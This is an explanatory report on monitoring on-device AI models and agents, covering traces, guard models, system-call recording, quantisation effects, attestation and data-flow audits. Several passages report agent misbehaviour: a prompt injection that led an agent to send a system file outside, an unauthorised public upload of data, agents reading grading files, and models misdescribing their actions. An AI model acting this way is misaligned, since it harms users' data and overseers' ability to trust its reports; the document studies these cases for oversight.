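| 4. Tool call | delete_file; 0.02 s; no error | File: chapter4_old.docx. Result: deleted |
| 5. Model call | local-4b; 964 tokens in, 22 out; 1.5 s; finished | A message that the agent has deleted one old draft |

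The two versions answer different questions:

| Question | Without content | With content |
|---|---|---|
| How much time and text did the task take? | 7 seconds; 2,666 tokens in, 117 out | The same |
| Did any step report an error? | No | No |
| Did the agent use its delete tool? | Yes, once | Yes, once |
| Which file did it delete? | Unknown | chapter4_old.docx |
| What had the student asked for? | Unknown | To delete the old drafts |
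| Was the file an old draft? | Unknown | Its name suggests so |
| Did she want to keep it? | Unknown | Unknown |

The trace without content is this useful only because the tool's name shows what it does. Many agents have a general tool that runs any command, so a default trace has the same entry whether the agent listed the files in a folder or deleted them.

One remedy is to make the model declare what each call is for. In the system that *EPISTEME* (2026) describes, coding agents give every tool call a type, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or changing something. Across 400 completed runs, two models ran 3,714 shell commands and declared 96.3% of them read-only. Such types form a short, fixed list, so a device could count them much as the wristband counts movements. The counts could show, for example, how often an agent checks its own changes. One of the two models followed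 73% of its declared changes directly with a check or a test. But the model chooses the type itself, and a command it declares read-only can still change a file.

Many coding agents already save far more than the default trace, in session logs on the user's own machine. *Soei* (2026) notes that these logs differ between vendors, are incomplete, change format without notice and may contain secrets. Hou and colleagues built a prototype that reads the logs in place and forwards no prompts. It merges them with the records of a gateway, a relay through which an agent's calls to a model can pass. The gateway had recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests (1.3%), because the others used subscription accounts that bypass it. The merge is uncertain because it matches records by time, model name and token count, and the researchers haven't measured how often it goes wrong.

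A trace can still be harmful when its content is left out. For example, a manager could rank developers by their retries, turns and costs. Hou and colleagues propose banning such rankings and reporting figures only for groups above a minimum size.

### Labelling exchanges on the device

If the text has to stay on the device, a second model there can read each exchange and send only a label. Existing guard models come close to this. They read a prompt, and optionally the response, and label it safe or unsafe, with the category of any hazard. Because the labels come from a fixed list, the counters and drift measures used for classifiers can be applied to them. A daily count of safe exchanges and of 14 kinds of hazard would take 60 bytes. The labels could also cover quality, such as whether the user had to repeat a request, but the published guard models concentrate on safety.

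*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) showed that a guard could run on an ordinary Android phone's processor. The guard took up 440 megabytes, produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then wrote at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the wait is for the first token. Many current guards are heavier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts them at 1 to 9 billion parameters and notes that they take seconds on a processor without a graphics chip.

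Running two models also takes about twice the computing resources of running one, according to *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). The paper instead recommends a soft prompt, a short set of learned numbers that steers the main model towards behaving as the two models do together. This adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. A soft prompt may well be the better way to make a phone's model safer, but it doesn't produce a separate verdict that the operator can count.

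Guarding an agent means checking its actions as well as its text. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a phone's apps through the screen. A small model can hold only a short stretch of text, but the evidence that an action is wrong may be many steps back, so the guard keeps a running summary of what later decisions will need. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a phone chip, it takes a median of 4.7 seconds per check, compared with 5.1 seconds for a model in the cloud. If the phone waited for a check at each of 20 steps, the task would take about a minute and a half longer. A guard that only gathers statistics could instead process the day's exchanges while the phone charges.

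MobileGrail also separates two labels that other guards merge. "Unsafe" marks the action that is itself a violation, while "block" can apply earlier, starting with the first action that the user's authorisation no longer covers. An operator who counts both could see how often agents begin to exceed their authorisation as well as how often they commit violations.

A guard's speed is easier to establish than its accuracy. Fedorov and colleagues found that their compressed guard scored about as well as the larger original, or better, but this doesn't show how accurate either would be for the users of a particular app. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six guards, including the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B, without adapting them to the task, and concluded that guards used this way are unreliable across tasks. Smaller guards also have more trouble with borderline cases.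 *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a version with 0.8 billion parameters for edge devices and one with 4 billion for ambiguous or adversarial prompts, and suggests that the larger one could review cases where the smaller one is uncertain. If the larger version doesn't fit on the phone, the app has to send those exchanges elsewhere, perhaps to protected server hardware.

Even a fairly accurate guard can produce misleading counts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, a fleet with 100,000 exchanges a day, all harmless, reports 1,000 hazards. If a new crime series gets people talking about murder and the error rate rises to 1.5%, the reported hazards go up by half, as they would if 500 more exchanges had really been harmful. The two cases can't be told apart from the counts alone. Checking a random sample by hand would help, as it does for classifiers, although people with something to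 hide are unlikely to share their exchanges.

### Recording what the agent does

The other alternative to collecting text is to record the agent's actions. A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Recording these calls captures activity that the agent's own log leaves out.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The agent's log contains one command and its output, but not the files the script opened or the hosts it contacted. In one test, an agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. Its log held a single entry for code that looked up seven titles, but the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

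*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that is meant to connect an agent's actions to the text that led to them. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, after automatically checking that they are safe. Some of these programs attach to the encryption functions that the agent uses to communicate with its model, and copy each prompt before encryption and each answer after decryption. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter follows every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and drops the rest of the computer's activity.

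AgentSight then uses three clues to match actions to answers: whether the action comes from the agent or one of its descendant processes, whether it follows an answer within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it involves a file name, address or command that appeared in the answer. A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, then reads the matched record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

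Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code, a coding agent whose model is remote, on a Linux server. Studying a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling a project 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, so the smallest difference may be noise. The second model adds further overhead, which they acknowledge but do not quantify.

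The AgentSight paper reports three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model flagged this as a loop. In the third, six coding agents shared a project, and the record showed that some were held up by files that others had locked. The cases show that the method can work, but not how often it misses events or raises false alarms.

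An action can also have effects after the agent has finished. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks these effects by marking the agent's processes in the kernel. Any file that a marked process writes gets a mark, and so does any process that later reads the file. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same computer read it. An ordinary application trace lost the connection between the agent and that program, but Agent-Warden reconstructed it in all 30 runs of each configuration. On a small ARM computer of the kind used at the edge, the overhead was 3.5%. The marks show only possible influence, because a process also gets one when a marked process that it started ends, even if it never uses the result.

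Most of this evidence comes from servers and desktop-class machines and only partly applies to phones. A model that runs inside the agent's own process exchanges no encrypted traffic with a server, so AgentSight as designed would record a fully local agent's actions but miss its model's output, unless engineers added another way to capture the text. Loading eBPF programs also requires high privileges, which a laptop's owner can grant but the maker of a phone app usually can't get. System-level recording doesn't avoid the privacy problem either. AgentSight copies whole prompts, and even a list of opened files may reveal private information through names such as "divorce_settlement.pdf".

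Bühler and colleagues avoid these obstacles by running agents in an isolated virtual machine, a method better suited to testing before release than to monitoring customers' laptops. They ran a coding agent on 77 tasks, three times each, with three different models. Among the tasks where every run passed its tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%, which checking only the results would not have revealed.

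### Text, action and reason

Establishing what a model wrote, what an agent did and why it did it requires different kinds of evidence. Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had already found the correct data on the local machine but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, solely to get a link that its browser tool could cite. A final answer with a link would not have revealed the upload. A system-level record would include the connection to that website, but the record could have been the same if the agent had been stealing the data.

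A model's text can also be wrong about its actions. A model may write that it deleted a file when it never called the delete tool, or run a script that does more than its name suggests. When the text and the system calls disagree, the system calls are better evidence of what happened.

To learn why a model behaved as it did, people often read its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Some providers return this text only in encrypted form. According to research cited in the 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, early signs from monitoring readable reasoning are promising, but more work is needed.

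In step 3 of the thesis trace, for example, the model wrote that chapter4_old.docx was an earlier draft. It may have inferred this from the word "old" in the filename. Or perhaps it would have deleted any file other than thesis.docx, and wrote the sentence because similar sentences usually come before a deletion. The text and the system calls are the same in both cases, so by the test for reports they can't establish which explanation is right.

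An experiment might show whether the file's name led the agent to delete it. The operator could rename the file to "chapter4_interviews.docx", run the task again and see whether the agent still deletes it. This requires the original prompt, the exact model and, ideally, the seed, a number that makes a model's random choices more repeatable. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, but without content capture the operator won't have a record of the prompt.

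### A deletion that only the user can judge

Suppose chapter4_old.docx contained an interview that the student had cut from her thesis and meant to use in an article. The agent has destroyed something she wanted, but every line of its trace is normal because the delete tool worked and her request, read literally, covered the file. A guard that checks for actions outside her authorisation would flag nothing.

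System-level recording does no better. AgentSpy has a rule against deleting files outside the agent's workspace, but this file was inside it. Agent-Warden tracks six operations, including reading, writing and renaming, but not deletion. Even a complete record of system calls would show only that the agent removed a file from the folder it was supposed to tidy.

Another student with an identical folder could make the same request when her old chapter really is worthless. The traces, labels and system calls could match exactly, and she would be pleased with the result. The two students differed only in what they wanted, and neither had recorded that on the laptop, so more detailed logging would not help.

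The operator can change the product so that the user supplies that fact. If the agent shows the file's name and asks before deleting it, the trace will contain her answer, but people who are asked often tend to approve without reading. The agent could instead move files to the recycle bin and record when someone restores one. A restored file is good evidence of a mistake, but one left in the bin is weak evidence of success, since the student may not look for her interview until she starts the article. Hou and colleagues describe a similar problem with coding agents, where an abandoned session looks the same as one whose result has yet to appear.

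## Knowing which model is running and whether its reports are true

Counters and traces are hard to interpret unless the operator knows which model produced them. Suppose the mushroom app's old model marks 5% of its answers as uncertain, and a new one marks 12% because it spreads its probabilities more widely. When a fifth of the phones have the new model, the fleet marks 6.4% of answers as uncertain. A month later, three fifths have it and the fleet marks 9.2%. The rate rose only because more phones have the new model, but if the reports don't include the model version, the operator can't tell whether people have started photographing harder mushrooms instead.

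The version number isn't enough either, because phones can also differ in their chips, their levels of quantisation, the code that prepares the image, and the runtime, which is the software that carries out the model's calculations.

### Five phones in front of one screen

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that measured how much results can differ between phones running identical weights. The researchers mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. Each phone photographed the same on-screen pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. One image classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the photos, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

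Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the images, at least one phone led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. Cidon and colleagues call this instability, and an operator who compared only accuracy would miss it.

The researchers then varied one part of the process at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 59–64% | 14–17% |
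| JPEG compression quality | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that turns raw sensor data into a picture | 50.0–54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system, with identical files | – | 0.6% |

Phones don't give access to their image processors, so the fourth row compares two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop. The comparison suggests that image processing matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the processing on any phone. The last row comes from five other phones. Two of them decoded JPEG files differently from the rest, and the disagreement disappeared when the researchers switched to PNG files.

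The model's answers could differ even on a single phone. When it was given two photos of a water bottle, taken moments apart without anyone touching the phone, it labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Training on matched photos from a Samsung phone and an iPhone reduced the instability between those two phones to 3.9%, compared with 7.2% for ordinary extra training. The study covered five kinds of object and one small model, so its percentages may not apply to current phones. But similar averages can hide different answers as a matter of arithmetic, and the same problem comes up again with language models.

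### Finding the faulty step with a reference run

Some differences between devices are mistakes. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) studies those that produce no error message. For example, MobileNet models take colour values from −1 to 1, while DenseNet models take values from 0 to 1. If an app gives a MobileNet model values from 0 to 1, the picture is in effect washed out, but the model still returns a label. The training software often converts the colour values internally, so the people who trained the model may not know to warn the app's programmers.

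Researchers introduced one mistake at a time into image classifiers on Pixel phones. Using a different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3%. Swapping the red and blue channels reduced it by 7 to 19%, and using the wrong numerical scale reduced it by up to 20%. Rotating the image 90 degrees reduced it by 21 to 39%.

ML-EXray finds such faults by running the same test images through the model on the phone, which logs the results, and through a trusted reference pipeline on a workstation. If the phone's accuracy is lower, the tool compares the values after every layer of the model. For each layer, it divides the root-mean-square difference between the two runs by the range of the layer's output, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate.

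If the two runs already differ at the model's input, the fault is in the preprocessing. If the inputs match and the difference jumps at a certain layer, the fault is in the code for that layer. Engineers can also write checks for particular causes. For example, a check can swap the red and blue channels in the phone's image. If the image then matches the reference, the channels were in the wrong order.

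In one case, an 8-bit MobileNet v2 had an accuracy of 0% on a phone. The runtime, TensorFlow Lite, had a fast version of each operation for real use and a slow, simple version for debugging. With the slow version, each layer's output differed from the reference by less than 10%. With the fast version, the difference jumped at the second layer, which pointed to a bug in the fast code for one type of convolution. MobileNet v3 failed even with the slow code, with the difference peaking at the layers that compute averages. Nobody had reported either bug before. The choice of processor hardly mattered in Cidon and colleagues' test, but the runtime can matter a great deal, so the record should include its version.

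Basic logging added at most 3 milliseconds and 0.41 kilobytes per image. The layer-by-layer check took from 14 seconds to more than 100 and produced logs of 44 to over 400 megabytes, so it suits a test phone better than a fleet. It doesn't need correct answers because the reference run supplies the expected values, but it therefore can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in both runs. The reference also has to be right, and an app team that writes its own may repeat the wrong scale in it.

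### What quantisation changes in a language model

In its simplest form, 8-bit quantisation divides a range of numbers into 255 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest step. For numbers between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008. If one outlier extends the range to 9, the step grows to 0.04. With 4 bits there are only 15 steps, so the step for the original range is 0.13. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, which can change an answer when two options are nearly tied.

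Average accuracy may not show that a model's answers have changed. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of answers that go from right to wrong plus the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the difference between those two shares, so they can cancel out. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits the flip rate to earlier work by Dutta and colleagues.

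*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model and its quantised copy can be equally accurate yet get different questions right. If both are right on 60% of questions, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 20%, quantisation would have changed 80% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The researchers also quantised four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits, and found that behaviour usually changed even when accuracy didn't.

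Measured flip rates are well below that limit but large enough to matter. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B judged which of two answers was better. Quantising the model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points because 96 of the changes were for the better and 94 for the worse. In the same test, Mistral-7B changed 8.0% of its decisions and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6%.

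The same paper gives a simple explanation for flips. Let m be the margin by which the original model prefers one answer, and ε the error that quantisation adds. The decision flips when ε has the opposite sign to m and is larger in size. Flips should therefore be concentrated where the margin is small. In two further models trained to score answers, about 96 to 98% of flips occurred where the margin was less than twice the typical error. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues similarly found in earlier work that quantisation reduces confidence most on examples where the original model was already unsure.

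Some of this change would happen without quantisation, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared the two sources of change on 562 prompts. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B received different safety labels on 18.9% of prompts, and an original run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%, a difference well within what chance would produce. With the randomness turned off, rerunning the original changed nothing, but most replies from an 8-bit copy were worded differently from the original's and 3 to 10% of the labels changed, with little effect on the overall rate. Measuring how many labels change because of quantisation therefore requires a baseline from repeated runs of the same copy.

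*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also found that 13 to 14% of responses flipped after quantization on two bias datasets and 21% on a third, even where the overall bias scores didn't change significantly.

A 4-bit copy of a guard model on cheap phones and an 8-bit copy on expensive phones could flag the same share of exchanges as unsafe, yet classify some of the same exchanges differently. Tests of the original model don't establish how either copy will handle a particular prompt.

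### When the phone maker replaces the model

A company that ships its own model decides when to change it. But many apps now use a language model built into the phone's operating system. Apple or Google is the developer, the app maker is the operator, and the model can change without an update to the app.

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps access to such a model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions, one for releases 26.0 to 26.3 of its operating systems, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The app gets the new model when the phone's owner installs the new system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the 26.4 release also improved the guardrails so that they block less harmless content. An app maker that counts blocked requests might see the number fall even though users were making the same requests as before. The iOS 27 version was a bigger change, and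 Apple described it as "rebuilt from the ground up" when introducing it in June 2026.

On iOS 27, the model that runs also depends on the phone. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes running the same 50 cases on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, with the same app, prompts and beta of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 completed 30 cases and made 222 tool calls, while the 17 Pro Max completed 49 and made 67. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones run different models, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 20 billion. This was one developer's test on unfinished software, but it shows that reports containing only the app and system versions can mislead. The app maker would see a single completion rate of 79%, when the rate was 60% on the iPhone 16 and 98% on the 17 Pro Max.

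In June 2026, Apple staff told developers in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* to expect different models on different hardware. An Apple engineer confirmed in *For Model Control & Metadata* that app makers can't keep an old version. According to another reply that month, in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, apps also had no way to look up the version. One workaround, from the thread *Use different model in foundation model*, was to check how much text the model could take in, because a limit of about 4,000 tokens indicated the smaller model. Apple has since added a "variant" property that identifies the model.

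Apple leaves most of the checking to app makers. Its *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells them to record what their prompts produce with the old model, compare that with the new model's output, and keep separate prompts for each version if necessary. They have to do this early, because both models are available together only during the beta period. Some companies had also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model for one task. Each adapter worked with only one model version, and an Apple reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple dropped support for adapters in its version 27 systems.

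On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano model for apps. Google's *Gemini Nano* explains that AICore distributes and updates the model, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request. Updates happen in the background. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, a phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days so it can switch back if the new one fails. An app that records the model's name only at installation could therefore mislabel its later reports.

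Apps can request the model's name at any time. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists nano-v2 for the Pixel 9 and nano-v3 for the Pixel 10. By late August 2026, Google had listed seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026). 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that this model comes in a fast version and a more capable one.

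*The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains that Google tries to keep quality steady by testing each feature with human raters, statistical measures and other language models, and by training adapters where a feature needs them. This should help with standard features such as summarising. But individual answers can still change when average quality stays steady, and an app that uses its own prompts needs its own tests.

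A useful configuration record would include the model version, its quantisation, the preprocessing code, the runtime, the operating system and the phone type. The record takes only a few bytes if the operator numbers the known combinations, but there can be thousands of them. Five model versions, three levels of quantisation, ten operating system versions and 40 phone types make 6,000 combinations, which leaves an average of about 17 phones in each group for a fleet of 100,000. Groups that small give noisy statistics and make individual phones easier to identify.

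### Remote attestation, step by step

The device writes its own configuration record, so an owner who has altered the software can make it name the approved model. Remote attestation gives the operator evidence that is harder to fake. For a security camera that detects people, it could work like this:

1. In the factory, the chip's manufacturer installs a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the private key, but its design keeps software from reading the key.
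2. When the camera starts, a small program in permanent memory computes a hash of the next program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, which changes if anyone alters the file. Each program then does the same for the next, up to the detector's code and weights. The chip adds each fingerprint m to a protected register R by the rule R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ m), which means that it joins m to the old value and hashes the result.
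3. The operator's verifier, a program on another machine, sends the camera a random number as a challenge.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge. The camera returns this signed statement and the list of fingerprints.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It then recomputes the register's value from the list, and compares each fingerprint with those of approved files.

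Software can add to the register but can't reset it without restarting the camera, so a malicious program can't remove the fingerprint that the camera took before running it. The fresh challenge prevents replays. Without it, the owner could save a valid statement on Monday, install an altered detector on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's statement.

Measurement often stops once the operating system has started, so it misses a model that an app loads later. Engineers have to add the model file to the chain of measurements themselves. On phones, app makers usually rely on services such as Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity, which help establish that a genuine app is running on a genuine device but don't identify the language model that answered a request.

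Attestation proves which code the camera loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that code, the register keeps the same value, so attestation doesn't detect the attack. The operator also has to tie the reports to the approved software, for example with a signing key that only this software can use. Otherwise the owner could use an unmodified camera to answer the attestation challenges while a laptop sends invented reports.

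A valid attestation statement doesn't establish that the camera saw a real scene, since someone may have held a photograph in front of the lens. Every phone in Cidon and colleagues' experiment was photographing a screen, which attestation would not have detected. A valid statement also doesn't show that the model is right, because a model that labels every death cap edible still has a valid fingerprint. Nor does it show that every report arrived. If the camera sends signed reports on Monday and Wednesday, both are valid even if its owner suppressed one on Tuesday. Numbering the reports would reveal that one is missing, but not why.

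Device owners can also use attestation to check the servers that process their telemetry. Attestation doesn't help with downloaded weights that run on someone's own software and send no reports.

### False and missing reports

Device owners may block telemetry to protect their privacy or save mobile data. A contractor who earns a bonus for reliable machines might resend an old report from a day when they worked well, and a competitor might invent reports from thousands of devices that don't exist.

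A simple average offers little protection against false reports. If k of n reports contain a false value v instead of the usual average a, the fleet's average moves by k(v − a)/n. For example, if 10,000 phones report an average of two crashes a month, changing one phone's report to a million raises the average to about 102.

The operator can limit the effect of false reports by capping each report, say at 20 crashes. One false report then moves the average by less than 0.002, and 100 of them move it only from 2 to about 2.2. However, the cap also hides a phone that really crashed 400 times, which may be the one engineers most need to examine. The median is harder to distort than the average, but it is useless for rare events because if most phones never crash, it is zero however often the others crash.

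Caps also work poorly for rare events and small groups. If 0.5% of phones have a serious fault and another 1% falsely claim to have it, the reported rate is three times the true one. If the operator sorts the fleet into the 6,000 configurations above, ten false reports would be a majority in a typical group of 17. Detailed configuration records make reports easier to interpret, but they also reduce the number of false reports needed to distort a result.

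Signing reports prevents anyone from altering the data unnoticed on its way to the operator. Numbering the signed reports also prevents replays. If the keys come from certified hardware, one laptop can't pretend to be 1,000 phones. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, more than the 40 bytes that a sensor with ten sound classes needs for its daily counts. Signing also ties each report to a particular device, which reduces privacy. An owner who controls the signing software can still sign false numbers, so signatures work best together with attestation.

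An operator can check whether a device runs the approved model by hiding test inputs among its normal inputs and comparing the outputs with those from a reference run. If a device invents a share f of its outputs and can't recognise the tests, it passes all t tests with probability (1 − f)ᵗ, assuming an invented output never matches by luck. A device that invents 10% of its outputs has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests and about a 1% chance of passing 44.

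Subtler substitutions are harder to catch. The 4-bit Qwen judge differed from the original on 6.37% of decisions, so a device that secretly used it would pass all 20 of 20 similar tests about 27% of the time. Devices running the correct model also differ slightly, for instance in JPEG decoding, so the operator has to tolerate a few mismatches, which makes substitutions even harder to detect. Comparing the model's probabilities instead of its final answers would catch more substitutions.

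Hidden tests also use the owner's battery. They have to look like normal inputs, because an owner who learns to recognise them can run the approved model only on the tests. A test image loaded as a file skips the camera and its image processing, where much of the disagreement between the phones in Cidon and colleagues' study probably arose.

None of these defences recovers a report that never arrives. Suppose 9,200 of 10,000 devices report and 184 of those, or 2%, have a fault. The fleet's true rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if all 800 silent devices are fine, to 9.8%, if they are all faulty. The operator could contact a random sample of the owners of silent devices, but some won't reply. It could also make the app stop working after a week without a successful report, but then someone on a long trip in the woods would lose the mushroom app, and offline use was one of the reasons for putting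 the model on the phone.

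## Observing data flows: what leaves the device and who can read it

If an app stops working unless it can send a weekly report, its users have good reason to ask what the report contains and who reads it. Five facts define a data flow: what data moves, where it comes from, who receives it, what they use it for and how long they keep it.

Changing any of the five makes a different flow. Suppose one version of the mushroom app sends a photo to a server for a second opinion, and the server deletes the photo after answering. In another version, the server returns the same answer but keeps the photo for two years to train the next model. The phone sends exactly the same data to the same server in both cases, so by the test for reports, nobody can establish the purpose or the retention period by watching the phone.

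### The flows of a hybrid assistant

For an invented hybrid assistant, a map of the flows might look like this:

| Flow | Data | Route | Purpose | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local inference | Prompt, related messages and calendar entries, answer | Between programs on the phone | Answering the request | Until the answer is ready |
| Server request | Prompt and the context that the phone selects | Phone to the company hosting the larger model | Answering harder requests | 30 days |
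| Crash report | Type of error, software version, part of the program's memory | Phone to the maker of a crash-reporting library | Fixing bugs | 90 days |
| Analytics | Daily counts of features used, average response time | Phone to operator | Deciding what to improve | Two years |
| Model update | Phone type and current version one way, new weights the other | Phone to download server and back | Replacing the model | Weights until the next update, download log for a year |
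| Human review | A sample of prompts and answers | Hosting company to a contractor | Measuring quality | Six months |

A data flow can reveal more than its name suggests. A crash report is meant to describe the software, but any program memory it includes may contain the prompt being processed at the time of the crash. A model update mostly brings data to the phone, but the download request reveals to a server that a phone of a certain type, at a certain internet address, has the app. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an early survey of on-device models, notes that developers can ship a new model with an app update or have the app download it separately. The app store receives the request for an app update, while the request for a separate download goes to whichever server the developer chose.

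Real assistants can have more flows than this. According to the September 2026 privacy text for Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into Apple's devices, a model on the phone identifies the most important notifications. When someone generates an image, the phone sends the description to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's specially protected servers. Questions about current events may go to the web through a search service. For some suggested images, the phone uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching an entry from a server's database without revealing which one. Users can turn on extensions that send requests to another company's model, such as ChatGPT.

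Other flows depend on the user's permission. Apple may collect aggregated trends, including trends in request topics, from users who agree to share device analytics. Apple (2025) also states that it keeps recordings of Siri requests only if the user opts in to help improve Siri.

### Flows that the operator didn't design

Most apps contain libraries written by other companies, for example to report crashes or show advertisements, and these libraries can add data flows that the operator didn't design. A library generally has the same permissions as the app. If the mushroom app has permission to read the phone's location so that users can mark their finds, a bundled advertising library can read it too and send it to the library's maker. The app maker might not find this flow by searching its own code. A later version of the library may also add new flows, so checking once isn't enough.

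The operating system can also add flows. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), an audit by the firm Lumia Security, found that Siri sent dictated messages, including WhatsApp messages, to Apple's servers outside Private Cloud Compute. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but Siri sends the dictated words to Apple before WhatsApp receives them. WhatsApp's programmers could therefore miss this flow even if they knew every flow in their own app.

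Siri also sent information about which apps the user had installed and which were active, along with the names of recordings that were playing. CyberScoop (2025) reports that Siri sent the content of messages even when the task didn't require it. Magid's presentation recommends blocking all traffic to one of the Apple addresses involved, and notes that this doesn't stop anything from working. Blocking a flow is a simple way to test whether a feature needs it, but an unnecessary flow may still have a legitimate use, such as making speech recognition more accurate.

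### What users can see

Users see only what the system discloses, apart from any access that the law gives them. Apple's devices offer an unusually direct disclosure, the Apple Intelligence & PCC (Private Cloud Compute) Report. The user turns on logging in the privacy settings, chooses how long a period to cover and later exports a file. The file lists requests sent from the device to PCC, including those that started on a watch. If the user has enabled extensions, it also lists requests that supported features sent to them.

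A missing entry in the report is weak evidence that no data left the phone, although an entry is good evidence that a request did. Suppose the student with the thesis exports her report and finds nothing for Tuesday afternoon. Her phone may have handled every request itself, but the report would also be blank if she hadn't turned logging on until Wednesday. Apple warns that the report may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. Data may also have left by another route, since Apple's description of the report mentions only Private Cloud Compute and extensions, not web searches or the ordinary Siri servers that Magid observed.

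Apple receives less detail about requests to Private Cloud Compute than the user does. It may collect the approximate size of each request and response, which features were involved and how long processing took. Apple says that it doesn't link this data to the user's account and that the data includes nothing about the content.

### Auditing an app from the inside

An outside auditor can look for data flows that neither the operator nor the system discloses. One way is to instrument the app, modifying it or the system around it to record what it does. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* with the vision models that Instagram and TikTok run on people's phones. West built a custom operating system to track the information, according to UW–Madison, where he worked on the project.

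*Impressively Scary* (2025), a follow-up study, describes how the researchers found the models. They decompiled the apps, turning the finished programs back into something closer to readable code, and searched the result for machine-learning terms. This failed for TikTok because the app defines some of its functions only while running, so they had to study it as it ran.

Instagram's model checked a photo for more than 500 concepts, and TikTok's estimated people's age and gender. TikTok's model received every camera frame while the camera was open, whereas Instagram's ran when the user selected an image to upload as a Reel, a short video post. In an update in Communications of the ACM, the team reported finding a new Instagram model with more than 1,500 concepts.

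None of this shows that the labels left the phone. In UW–Madison's *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone*, West explains that Instagram analyses a photo as soon as someone selects it, even if they then discard it, and stores the results on the phone. The team had no evidence that anyone accessed or sent the results, but they could still leave the phone later, in an upload that didn't happen during the study. The researchers also read both companies' privacy policies but couldn't confidently match any of the terms to the models, so they couldn't tell what the data was for.

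### Auditing an app from its traffic

The other approach is to capture traffic. The auditor connects a phone to a router they control and records each packet, the unit in which networks carry data. They can see the address of every server the phone contacts, and often its domain name, because the phone has to look the name up. They can also see how much data goes each way and when. But apps normally use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so the auditor can't read the content.

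An auditor who controls the phone can often read its encrypted traffic. They install a certificate that makes the phone trust a relay, which decrypts the traffic, records it and encrypts it again. Some apps refuse any certificate except their maker's own, so the auditor has to modify the app or the operating system. Someone else on the same Wi-Fi network cannot do this without first gaining control of the phone.

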